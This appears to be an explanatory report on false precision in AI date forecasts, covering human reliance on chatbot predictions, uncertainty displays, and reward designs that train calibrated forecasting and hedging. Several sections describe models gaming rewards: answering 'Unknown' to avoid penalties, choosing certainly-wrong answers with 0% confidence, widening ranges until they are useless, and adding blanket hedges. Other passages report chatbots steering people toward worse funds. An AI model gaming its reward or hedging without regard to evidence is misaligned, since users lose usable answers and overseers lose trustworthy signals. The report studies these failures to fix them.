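One argument against worrying about false precision is that people don't take a computer's predictions at face value, and Gaertig and Simmons's studies support it. In nearly every study where people chose between their own forecasts and the advice, most kept their own, even though the advice was more accurate except when it was deliberately random. When basketball fans had to choose one set of predictions for all the games, only 10% chose the model's best guesses when they came without intervals, and 18% did when they came with them. People also followed good advice about 8 percentage points more often than random advice.

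However, someone can discount a forecast heavily and still be misled by it. In two of the studies, people revised their own number after seeing the model's, and Gaertig and Simmons measured how far they moved on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average weight was about 0.3 for football scores and about 0.5 for the number of Covid-19 deaths in the United States by 1 August 2020. Suppose someone thinks the ageing pill is 20 years away and a chatbot answers "four years". Their estimate falls to about 15 years with a weight of 0.3 and to 12 with a weight of 0.5, although the chatbot may have had no evidence for its answer.

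People may also be less likely to discount chatbots than the statistical models in those studies. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Conversations with an AI were also much more persuasive than a message that only stated which answer was correct. The sports fans, by contrast, saw only a number, with no argument for it, on a subject they presumably felt they knew. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by J. Liu and colleagues in which conversations with language models changed people's answers to forecasting questions.

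*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from an AI assistant. One version of the assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Excluding one question with an extreme result, the improvement was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

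So an overconfident assistant can still be better than a weak one that gives no numbers, but this doesn't show that its overconfidence was harmless. Both assistants used a better model than the control, as well as giving numbers. The overconfident one also seems to have helped less once the unusual question was removed, though that comparison is tentative because only five questions were left. The improvement may also have come from information about the events, which users could keep while ignoring the false certainty. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether they did.

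People also can't rely on their own judgment to correct a model's overconfidence. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports on a study that compared people with four language models on tasks that included predicting football games and Academy Awards. Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident about how well they would do. Sun and colleagues found that a model's help can even add to people's overconfidence.

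### Warnings on the screen

Software can mark uncertainty visually instead of relying on the model's wording, but this sometimes has the wrong effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail. Marking individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often and did not change their confidence in their final answers. People were less confident when the display gave a single indication for the whole answer or marked the relations stated in it, but those who saw the relations marked also clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches.

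*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found a similar pattern in how long people spent on each search task. They took longer when the answer included reference links and less time when the software highlighted uncertain parts. Less time may not mean less thought, since highlighting could lead people to the doubtful passage faster. But if the first study's results carry over to dates, highlighting "three to five years" might make readers accept the rest of the reply more readily. Saying that the whole timeframe is a guess would probably be safer.

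Users may not want such warnings until they have to make a judgment based on the answer. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants chose between a ChatGPT answer with its falsehoods marked and the same answer without the marks. A clear majority preferred the unmarked version. When they knew they would then have to judge whether a sentence was true or false, seeing only the version they had chosen, they split almost evenly. The raters whose choices are used to train chatbots may likewise reject warnings that they would want before deciding something themselves.

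### Acting on a date

A modest change in what people believe can have a large effect on what they choose, because a decision often depends on whether an estimate crosses some threshold. In Zhang and Schwarz's last experiment, people estimated the real battery life of a satellite navigation device. They expected about 89 minutes when the battery was described as lasting "up to 2 hours" and 106 when it was described as lasting "up to 120 minutes". Another 84 people imagined renting a device for a 90-minute hike and chose between this one and a more expensive one with a longer battery life. When the descriptions used hours, 26% chose the cheaper device, compared with 57% when they used minutes. Using minutes raised the expected battery life by only 17 minutes, but that moved it from just under the length of the hike to comfortably over it.

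The wording of a probability can also change what people do, even when they take it to mean the same number. Teigen describes an experiment in which people advised a patient on whether to try a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a probability of 30% to 35%. Among those who saw only numerical probabilities, 58% recommended it. Two chatbots could therefore express the same chance of an ageing pill by 2031 in different words and give users very different ideas of whether to plan for it.

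Direct evidence shows that AI advice changes choices as well as opinions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. The advice concerned a choice between products, though, and people may be more cautious about a date.

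### Who is most at risk

Delay in finding out whether a forecast was right is probably the most important risk factor, given how much feedback mattered in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Teigen likewise notes that confident speakers seem more credible until listeners find out how accurate they have been. Someone who uses a delivery app every week finds out within an hour, but a person who asks about the ageing pill may wait years, by which time they will probably be using a different model. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing how often a model's short-term forecasts had been right, though a good record over three months would be weak evidence for the accuracy of a ten-year forecast.

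People who know the subject should be somewhat harder to mislead. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, assistants arguing for the truth had an advantage over those arguing for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. People who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking also resisted persuasion best. A drug developer who knows how long trials take might therefore question "three to five years", while a reader without that knowledge can judge it only by the chatbot's wording. That reader may also be the most likely to regard the chatbot as an expert, the condition under which Zhang and Schwarz found that fine units mattered.

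High stakes make an error more harmful, but it is less clear that they make people more careful. *Fool Me, Fool Me* suggests that responsibility makes some people want warnings, yet the investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment followed the chatbot even after learning of the bank's interest. Someone might spend their retirement savings early because they expect the ageing pill to be available within five years and to let them work for longer. If the pill has a 40% chance of never arriving and otherwise follows the 20% example, there is a 60% chance that it won't be on sale by then. They could doubt the chatbot's exact window and still make the same plan.

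## Training models on how dated predictions turn out

Developers can try to train a chatbot to give accurate probabilities by using forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Such a chatbot would do less harm to people who plan around its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to a question, and a program assigns each a number called a reward. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely.

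Training doesn't encourage a model to express uncertainty unless the reward measures it. Suppose a developer gives one point for naming the right one-year window and nothing otherwise. As in the earlier grading example, the best answer for an event with a 20% chance each year is "within a year", so training will push the model towards that answer even though it is right only 20% of the time. Adding "but this is very uncertain" to the answer doesn't change its score.

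### A score for the whole distribution

The CRPS, described earlier as a way to test forecasts, can also serve as a reward once its sign is reversed, because lower scores are better. Let *F*(*t*) be the forecast probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and let *T* be the time when it happens. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *I*(*t*))² d*t*,

where *I*(*t*) is 1 if *T* is at or before *t* and 0 otherwise, and the integral runs from now onwards.

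In the 20% example, the correct distribution is *F*(*t*) = 1 − 0.8^*t*. If the event happens after four years, the forecast's loss is *F*² at each moment before then, which adds up to 0.57. The loss is (1 − *F*)² at each moment afterward, which adds 0.38, for a score of 0.95 years. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the loss at time *t* is *F*(1 − *F*), because the event has happened by then with probability *F*(*t*). This adds up to 2.24 years over all times.

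| Forecast | Event after 1 year | Event after 4 years | Event after 12 years | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 1.45 | 0.95 | 5.89 | 2.24 |
| Spread evenly from 3 to 5 years | 2.67 | 0.17 | 7.67 | 2.89 |
| Median date only (3.1 years) | 2.11 | 0.89 | 8.89 | 3.11 |

The narrow window scores best if the event happens four years after the prediction, so training on that one event would encourage false precision. Over thousands of events, the correct distribution has the best average score.

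### Paying for stated confidence

Most researchers have tried something simpler, in which the model gives one answer and states its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the average reward is *p*². Reporting any other confidence lowers it, and choosing an answer more likely to be right raises it.

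Damani and colleagues prove that this works for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty instead, a model with 50% confidence in its answer would score −0.19 on average. It could score zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Rewarding only correct answers produced 63.0% accuracy, with an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Their reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points. When they asked the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty, its gap fell only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states during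 its reasoning.

If a model could choose the width of its own timeframe, this reward would teach it to give calibrated predictions that are too wide to be useful. In the 20% example, "three to five years" with a calibrated confidence of 18% scores 0.03 on average, while "within ten years" scores 0.80 and "before the year 3000" scores almost 1. A developer would have to fix the width in advance or use a score such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards sharpness as well as calibration.

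Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used confidence rewards for forecasting. They used language models to generate about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained Qwen3-8B to give a short answer with a probability. When they based the reward only on whether the answer was correct, the model's probabilities were so inaccurate that stating 0% every time would have scored better.

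Damani and colleagues' reward improved the model's confidence estimates, but the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average, so training did little to encourage such guesses. Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which raises that average to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Their finished model had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than GPT-OSS-120B, a model 15 times its size.

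An unlikely guess can be useful for elections, but for the ageing pill, the extra point would encourage a model to name a year where it might have written "Unknown". That year could mislead anyone who didn't see the low probability beside it. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numeric answers, so their data can't show whether this would happen.

### Training on deadlines

A model answers a deadline question with a probability, so it doesn't have to choose between guessing and abstaining. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on more than 100,000 such questions, using the Brier score as the reward. About 10,000 of the questions came from Polymarket, and software generated the rest. The average of seven forecasts from the trained model was more accurate than OpenAI's o1,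 a leading model at the time, but less accurate than the market's prices.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a logarithmic reward on 5,120 questions generated from news. The log score is safe here because the model can't deliberately choose a wrong answer. After training, it outperformed a Qwen3 model seven times its size.

In a later experiment, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules on 7,076 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The rules produced different models. One that concentrates on errors near 50% hardly improved calibration, reducing the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from 11.0 points to 9.5. The Brier and log rewards improved calibration more. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences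 may be due to chance.

| Model and test questions | Reward | Brier score before and after | Calibration gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, Polymarket | Brier | 0.215 to 0.190 | 8.9 to 6.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | Log | 0.247 to 0.179 | 21.8 to 10.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, news | Brier | 0.186 to 0.165 | 11.0 to 5.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, news | Log | 0.186 to 0.165 | 11.0 to 4.3 points |

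The tests used different questions, so the rows don't show which model forecasts best. But training improved both accuracy and calibration in each case.

A proper scoring rule can still produce extreme overconfidence if the training method distorts it. In the 2025 experiment, GRPO, the standard method, divided each reward by the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. Of the resulting forecasts, 39% were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. Many of the 39% were exactly 0% or 100%.

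Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and the model tries forecasts of 0% and 5%. If the event doesn't happen, 0% scores better by 0.0025. If it does, 5% scores better by 0.0975, which is enough to make 5% the better forecast on average. After the division, both differences have the same size, so training pushes the model towards 0%, which scores better 19 times out of 20. Many events are this unlikely to happen by a deadline only weeks away, and the distortion would teach a model that they are impossible.

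### Events that haven't happened yet

Developers can learn from an event that misses its deadline, but only after the deadline has passed. Suppose someone collects questions about whether events will happen within five years, then trains a model on the answers available after one year. If each event has a 20% annual risk, a fifth of the questions will have resolved, all as "yes". The model would learn to answer 100%, although the correct probability at the outset was 67%. Turtel and colleagues removed this bias from their 2025 test by keeping only questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset. They describe no such step for their training questions.

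Training directly on dates has the same problem. If the data stop after three years, as in the earlier example of a test limited to resolved questions, a model trained only on events that have happened will learn that they take about 15 months and always happen within three years. It would learn the same thing if 40% of all the events, or even 90%, were never going to happen, because those events are not in its training data.

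As in testing, the solution is to include the unresolved events and stop the CRPS integral when the data end. For an event that hasn't happened by then, *I*(*t*) is 0 throughout, so the penalty at each moment is *F*². Training on only the resolved events would favour the overoptimistic model, which scores 0.49 on them over the three years, while the correct distribution scores 0.80. When all the events are included, the overoptimistic model scores 0.84 and the correct distribution 0.53.

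*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) adapts other scores in a similar way, by scoring the forecast of whichever comes first, the event or the end of observation. The choice of score still matters after this adjustment. In a simulation for *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), the CRPS and the log score ranked five imaginary forecasters correctly, but an improper score gave the best result to one who systematically predicted events too early.

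Any forecast that gives some probability to "never" also needs an end date. If its cumulative probability levels off at 60% and the event happens, it is penalized 0.16 for every later year, so without an end date its CRPS would be infinite.

The model learns nothing about what happens after scoring stops. In the version of the 20% example with a 40% chance of "never", the probability that the event has happened is 12% after one year, 22% after two and 29% after three. An event that is certain to happen eventually, with an annual risk of 10.9%, has almost the same probabilities: 11%, 21% and 29%. Three years of outcomes would barely distinguish the two cases, even though by year 20 the probability is 59% in the first and 90% in the second.

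### Learning from patients and unfinished programs

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a language model that writes numbers digit by digit can learn from an unresolved case. Suppose a model predicts a four-digit year, and we know only that the event hadn't happened by the end of 2028. Training should raise the total probability of all later years without favouring any of them. That total is the probability of 2029, plus the probability of any year beginning with 203 to 209, 21 to 29, or 3 to 9. To add these up, the model needs to calculate its next-digit probabilities at only four points, instead of once for each of thousands of years.

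In a test on the running times of programs for graphics chips, artificial time limits cut off 45% of the training runs. The method gave a CRPS 6.8% lower than dropping the unfinished runs did. Replacing each unfinished run with a single representative number was worse than dropping it, and raised the CRPS by 15%. A developer who recorded the ageing pill's arrival as 2029 because it hadn't arrived by 2028 would be making the same mistake.

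The method assumes that, given the model's inputs, the reason for the missing information doesn't depend on the true time. This holds if all the data have a common closing date, but not if a database's editors stop following projects that seem hopeless.

*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMSurvival, a system that learns which of two patients will have an event first instead of predicting times. In the paper's example, patient A has the event after five years and patient B after ten, while doctors lose track of patient C after eight. A had the event before B, and also before C, who was still free of it at year five. Nobody knows whether B or C came first, so the system leaves out that pair. Patient C still contributes to training through the pair with A, although C's date is unknown.

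LLMSurvival scores a new patient by making 50 comparisons with patients from the training data and reporting how often the new patient is likely to have the event first. Wei and colleagues trained a small Llama model to predict bone fractures and deaths in intensive care. On the concordance index, the measure of ranking used in the cancer study, the Llama model scored 0.776 for deaths and 0.742 for fractures. The Cox model, a standard statistical method, scored 0.753 and 0.737. The margins of error overlap, so the Llama model's advantage is uncertain, particularly for fractures.

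This approach could teach a model that the ageing pill will probably arrive after some other technology, but not when either will arrive. A model could put every event in the right order and still predict all of them decades too early.

Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, trained a language model to reproduce the risk estimates of a Cox model, which accounts for censored patients. The language model's estimates were reasonably well calibrated on new patients. But this method requires first fitting a Cox model to many similar cases, which is impossible for a one-off invention.

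### Has anyone trained a model on whole distributions of dates?

None of the experiments described here rewarded a model for its full distribution of calendar dates for world events. The closest ones either trained models on distributions of other quantities or had a model produce date distributions but scored only one point on each.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, treat a model's repeated answers as a distribution and base the reward on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For a set of answers, the CRPS is their average distance from the truth minus half the average distance between them, so variety improves the score if the average distance from the truth stays the same. Each answer's reward is how much including it improves the set's score.

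In their example, the answers are 3, 4 and 8, and the truth is 5. If these are years, rewarding each answer separately favours 4 and penalises 8. Scoring the answers as a set gives 8 the same reward as 4, 0.36, because 8 covers the possibility of a late event. It gives 3 only 0.11, because 4 already covers the early side.

Rewarding repeated answers in this way might counteract the collapse onto one answer that Jang and colleagues observed. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes that ordinary reward training can concentrate most of a model's probability on single outputs. Park and colleagues found better calibration and smaller errors on program speeds, memory use and chemical properties. But a user who asked such a model once would still get a single number, so the software would have to ask many times and show the range.

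A model could instead give a probability for each of several periods, such as each of the next ten years and "later or never". *GPU Forecasters* (2026) applies a CRPS reward to probabilities over ranges of program speed. This reward penalizes probability placed one range away from the truth less than probability placed several ranges away, whereas the Brier score for multiple-choice questions treats all wrong options alike. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment, forecasting agents give only probabilities on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

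The forecasting company Mantic came closest to training on dates. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a deadline. The model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each its own distribution of dates, and assigns each a weight. Software combines the weighted distributions into one curve and reads off the probability that the event happens by the deadline.

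On a Metaculus scale where 50% answers score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose with training from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved as "yes" in the previous contest, would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research and curve-drawing tools, training added only 3 points. Mantic didn't test the two separately, so the curves may not explain the difference.

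The reward was the Brier score at the question's deadline, so it didn't directly check the rest of the curve. A fairly small change, scoring each curve at a few randomly chosen deadlines, would fix this. The CRPS is the sum of the squared errors at all deadlines, so a random sample of them gives the right result on average. Yan and colleagues trained a model this way on simulated numbers, checking two of 9,999 possible thresholds for each example. Its CRPS was only 1.5% worse than that of a model trained in the ordinary way to assign high probability to the exact answer. Mantic's method could use the same technique if the deadlines were random and had all passed, but the deadlines question writers choose aren't random because they tend to follow the news.

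### Forecasts that resolve too late

However good the reward is, developers can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. They can't wait years for that, so they ask a model about events that resolved after its training cutoff. The longest usable horizon is roughly the time between that cutoff and the present. Mantic's questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, about 16 months, and the questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks. Training on ten-year forecasts in this way would require a model with no training data from after 2016.

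*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* proposes using older events that a model recalls poorly. This could lengthen the forecast horizons, but such obscure events may be unlike the arrival of an important drug. Market prices are another substitute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats them as the best approximation to the true probability when it doesn't use outcomes. A price for 2035 is available today, but a model trained on it would also learn the market's mistakes.

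Using past events can also give the model access to information it shouldn't have. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes two kinds of leak, in which the model's inputs contain information from after the prediction date or its training text already includes the outcome. Either can make a forecaster look better than it is. Live questions avoid the problem but are slow, according to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), whose method instead filters later information out of web searches.

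Leaks can also spoil training. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues initially selected contained the answer word for word. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, and removing the leaks reversed the decline. Perhaps the model had learned to look for the answer in the question.

Questions about dates can leak information in a less obvious way. If software writes a question from an article reporting that an event happened, the correct answer can't be that the event never happens. To avoid this, a developer would need to write the questions from articles published beforehand, as *Future-as-Label* does, and keep the questions about events that didn't happen.

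### From ninety days to ten years

Calibration carries over partly between subjects, but a model calibrated on questions that resolve soon may not be as well calibrated on distant ones. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting training improved calibration on general-knowledge and science questions. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on the kind of question used in training and 21 points on other kinds. The 21-point gap was still much smaller than the 46 points produced by rewarding only correct answers.

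Only 27% of the training questions in the comparison of scoring rules resolved as "yes", so the training favours a default of "no". That default suits short deadlines but can be wrong for long ones. An event with a 20% annual risk has a 5% chance of happening within 90 days, but an 89% chance within ten years.

Chandak and colleagues tested longer horizons with Paleka and colleagues' consistency questions, which run to 2028. Their paper reports that training reduced contradictions by 44% on a measure based on guaranteed betting profits, but their online summary, *OpenForecaster*, gives an overall reduction of only 15% on that measure. The summary shows a 67% reduction for the rule behind deadline coherence, while contradictions between an event and its opposite became 46% worse. The training may therefore have helped the model order its probabilities correctly across deadlines, which is only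 a weak requirement.

A more direct test would be to train a model only on questions that resolve within a month, then measure its calibration at three months, six months and a year. If the gap between its probabilities and the outcomes grew steadily, developers would have a reason to widen the date ranges in its longer forecasts. If the gap stayed small, that would be some reason to trust its forecasts two or three years ahead, but only weak evidence that it can forecast an anti-ageing pill, which might take twenty years or never arrive.

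## Training and instructing models to word uncertainty about timing

Mantic's model gave probabilities for a range of dates, but a chatbot's user sees only a sentence. Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities for the ageing pill could write "by the end of 2031" without giving any of them. Some researchers have therefore tried to improve how models word their predictions, either by training the models or by changing their instructions.

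### Rewarding a passage for its readers' forecasts

Linguistic calibration means that the confidence a text expresses matches how often its claims are right. Earlier researchers defined this for single claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended it to whole passages, defining a model as calibrated if people can make calibrated forecasts from what it writes.

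They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs in reply to the same request, and a stronger model combined them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer to a music question, the combined version expressed about 90% confidence in it. Training on these combined paragraphs taught the model to include statements of confidence. The second stage used reinforcement learning:

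1. Software turns a trivia question with a known answer into a broader request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. Another model, standing in for a human reader, lists the possible answers it finds in the paragraph and gives each a probability.
4. The writer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

The logarithmic score is proper, so the writer does best when the reader ends up with the right probabilities. A false "certainly" anywhere in the passage lowers the reward because it misleads the reader.

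Band and colleagues then tested the model with human and simulated readers, who were told to ignore anything they already knew about the answers. The readers' forecasts were at least as accurate as those based on text from a version trained only to be correct, and much better calibrated. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions. Calibration was also comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 answered far more questions correctly.

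In one example from Band and colleagues, models were asked for a biography of Rory Byrne, a racing-car designer. The version trained for correctness wrote that he was born in 1949, when he was actually born in 1944, and gave four other specific years. The linguistically calibrated version gave no years and attached percentages to several claims about his career. This removed the false precision, but also any information about when things happened. Band and colleagues also noticed that, across the biographies, the first stage of training alone made claims less precise and more often correct.

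Later methods differ mainly in where the confidence comes from. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists several methods, including training a model to learn from a larger, better-calibrated model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and corrects its hedges after it has written an answer, but its best results require sampling many answers, which takes a lot of compute. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that explicit prompting or fine-tuning can make models' hedges better calibrated.

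### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Band and colleagues' reward requires questions with known answers. Eikema and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching hedges to how consistently a model answers. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and calculated the share of the other answers that agreed with each one. They then chose a hedge from a table based on how people interpret such words, with "possible" for 40% to 55% agreement and "very likely" for 80% to 90%. Another model rewrote each answer to include its hedge, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

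They measured how closely the wording matched the model's consistency, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. In many of the remaining errors, the model hedged too much on questions where it was consistent.

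This method could produce absurd forecasts if developers applied it to single years. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, and a model's repeated answers follow the correct distribution, naming the first year 20% of the time and the fifth year 8% of the time. The table assigns "almost impossible" to anything between 10% and 20%, and "impossible" to anything lower. The model would learn to call the event almost impossible in each of the first four years and impossible in every year after that, although it is certain to happen eventually.

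Similarly, more than half of the trained OLMo model's answers to the factual questions contained one of these two hedges, as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". For a forecast, the remedy is to choose a longer window before choosing the hedge. "Within ten years" has an 89% chance, so it would correctly get "very likely". If the model named the same year every time, the table would label that year "certain", which is the opposite error.

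A newer method trains models to score their confidence, then converts the scores into words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how consistent the model's answers were across repeated attempts. The models also predicted how well their scores would match, and training gave extra weight to good answers for which this prediction was accurate. A separate model then turned the scores into hedges, so developers could change the hedging style without retraining.

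Across ten sets of questions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average match from 0.60 to 0.84 for the scores and 0.82 for the hedges. Eikema and colleagues' method reached 0.66 on the same test, which used a revised version of their measure.

### Changing the prompt

*MetaFaith* requires no training, so it also works with models whose weights are private. A strong model writes a system prompt that describes the chatbot as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 for how well its wording matched the consistency of its answers when it was simply asked to express uncertainty. MetaFaith raised the score to 0.75. Prompts with only the hedging advice reached 0.68 to 0.69, so the advice accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83%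 of the time.

The gains are smaller in Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the same kind of prompt raised Llama's average from 0.60 to 0.67 and lowered its accuracy from 31% to 28%. Even with such prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

None of these training and prompting studies tested forecasts of when an event will happen. They used questions that already had answers, in subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics.

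### One forecast worded four ways

Suppose it is the start of 2027 and the ageing pill has a 40% chance of never arriving. If it does arrive, its timing follows the 20% example. A chatbot could word its answer in any of these ways:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare date | "The pill will go on sale by the end of 2031." |
| Hedged date | "The pill will probably go on sale by the end of 2031." |
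| Range with probabilities | "There is a 40% chance that the pill never goes on sale. If it does, there is an 80% chance that this happens between mid-2027 and early 2037." |
| What has to happen first | "The pill can't go on sale until a large trial succeeds and regulators approve it, so I can't give a date." |

A reader given only the date would expect the pill within five years, but the chance of that is 40%. Adding "probably" weakens the claim but still overstates the chance. "Possibly" would be closer, since people take "possible" to mean about 37% on average. With either word, the reader still can't tell whether the pill would otherwise arrive a little late or never.

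The third version separates those outcomes. It also shows how uncertain the date is, because the range covers almost ten years but has only a 48% chance of containing the pill's arrival. However, someone deciding whether to retire in 2031 would have to work out the chance of having the pill by then, so a chatbot that knew about the plan should give the 40% figure directly.

A forecaster who knows only the yearly rate can't write the fourth version. If a trial had to run until the end of 2029, the chance of a sale before then would be zero, whereas the constant-risk calculation gives 29%. Naming the trial therefore adds information, and readers can revise their expectations when its results appear. But the sentence would be the same whether the trial was almost sure to succeed or almost sure to fail. A model with evidence about both the steps and their chances should combine the third and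 fourth versions.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduces the company's document, which includes a section on the "high standards of honesty" it wants Claude to hold. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on OpenAI's document, lists "Express uncertainty" among the spec's rules and classes it as a guideline, a weaker default than the user-level rule "Do not lie".

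A model could follow a general rule like this by writing "probably by the end of 2031", which expresses uncertainty but gives the wrong impression of the odds. The rule in the extracted ChatGPT prompts against estimating future work is much more specific, but it covers only the assistant's own tasks. A similarly specific rule for world events could require the model to give the chance that the event never happens and the basis for any date.

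Written principles also don't guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the document, which covers honesty and factuality. Such tests could include questions like the one about the ageing pill.

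### When every answer has a hedge

A developer who penalises only overconfidence may train a chatbot to add "but timelines are highly uncertain" to every prediction. The caveat protects the chatbot from being wrong, but it doesn't help users tell which dates to rely on.

Calibration alone doesn't rule this out, because a forecaster can be calibrated while giving the same long-run figures every day. Suppose half of a set of events have a 10% chance of happening by their deadlines and the other half have a 70% chance. A model that answers 40% every time is calibrated, but a user can't tell from its answers which events are likely. Its average Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the correct probabilities.

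A reward based on readers' forecasts also penalises empty hedging, but the size of the penalty depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose that "I cannot say when" leaves a reader at 50% for any deadline. With a one-year deadline, for the version of the ageing pill in the table above, this answer would earn an average reward of −0.69, compared with −0.37 for a passage that conveyed the correct 12%. With a five-year deadline, it would still earn −0.69, but a passage that conveyed the correct 40% would earn only −0.67. If developers trained only on five-year deadlines, replacing "I cannot say when" with a useful answer would barely increase a model's reward. They would need to ask about a range of deadlines, including some where the event is very likely or very unlikely.

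Models already use different hedges for similar levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used each hedge, again estimating confidence from repeated answers. This method allows for a model that uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently.

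The typical spread among GPT-5's hedges was only 16% of their average, so if they averaged 70% confidence, a typical one would be about 11 points higher or lower. The order of the hedges was often unstable too. When Liu and Cohan counted unhedged sentences as a category, Qwen3-32B's rankings on different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without that category, the correlation fell to 0.27. A reader could therefore learn something from whether this model hedged, but much less from which hedge it chose.

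Prompts similar to MetaFaith's made the hedges harder to tell apart in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the average to 13%. So a prompt can improve the overall match between wording and confidence while making "likely" and "possibly" more alike. This is another reason to state deadline probabilities as numbers.

"I cannot say when" is the right answer when a model has no evidence about timing. But a model that hedges just as much about eclipses and scheduled elections has only learned to hedge regardless of the evidence.

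### From trivia to forecasts

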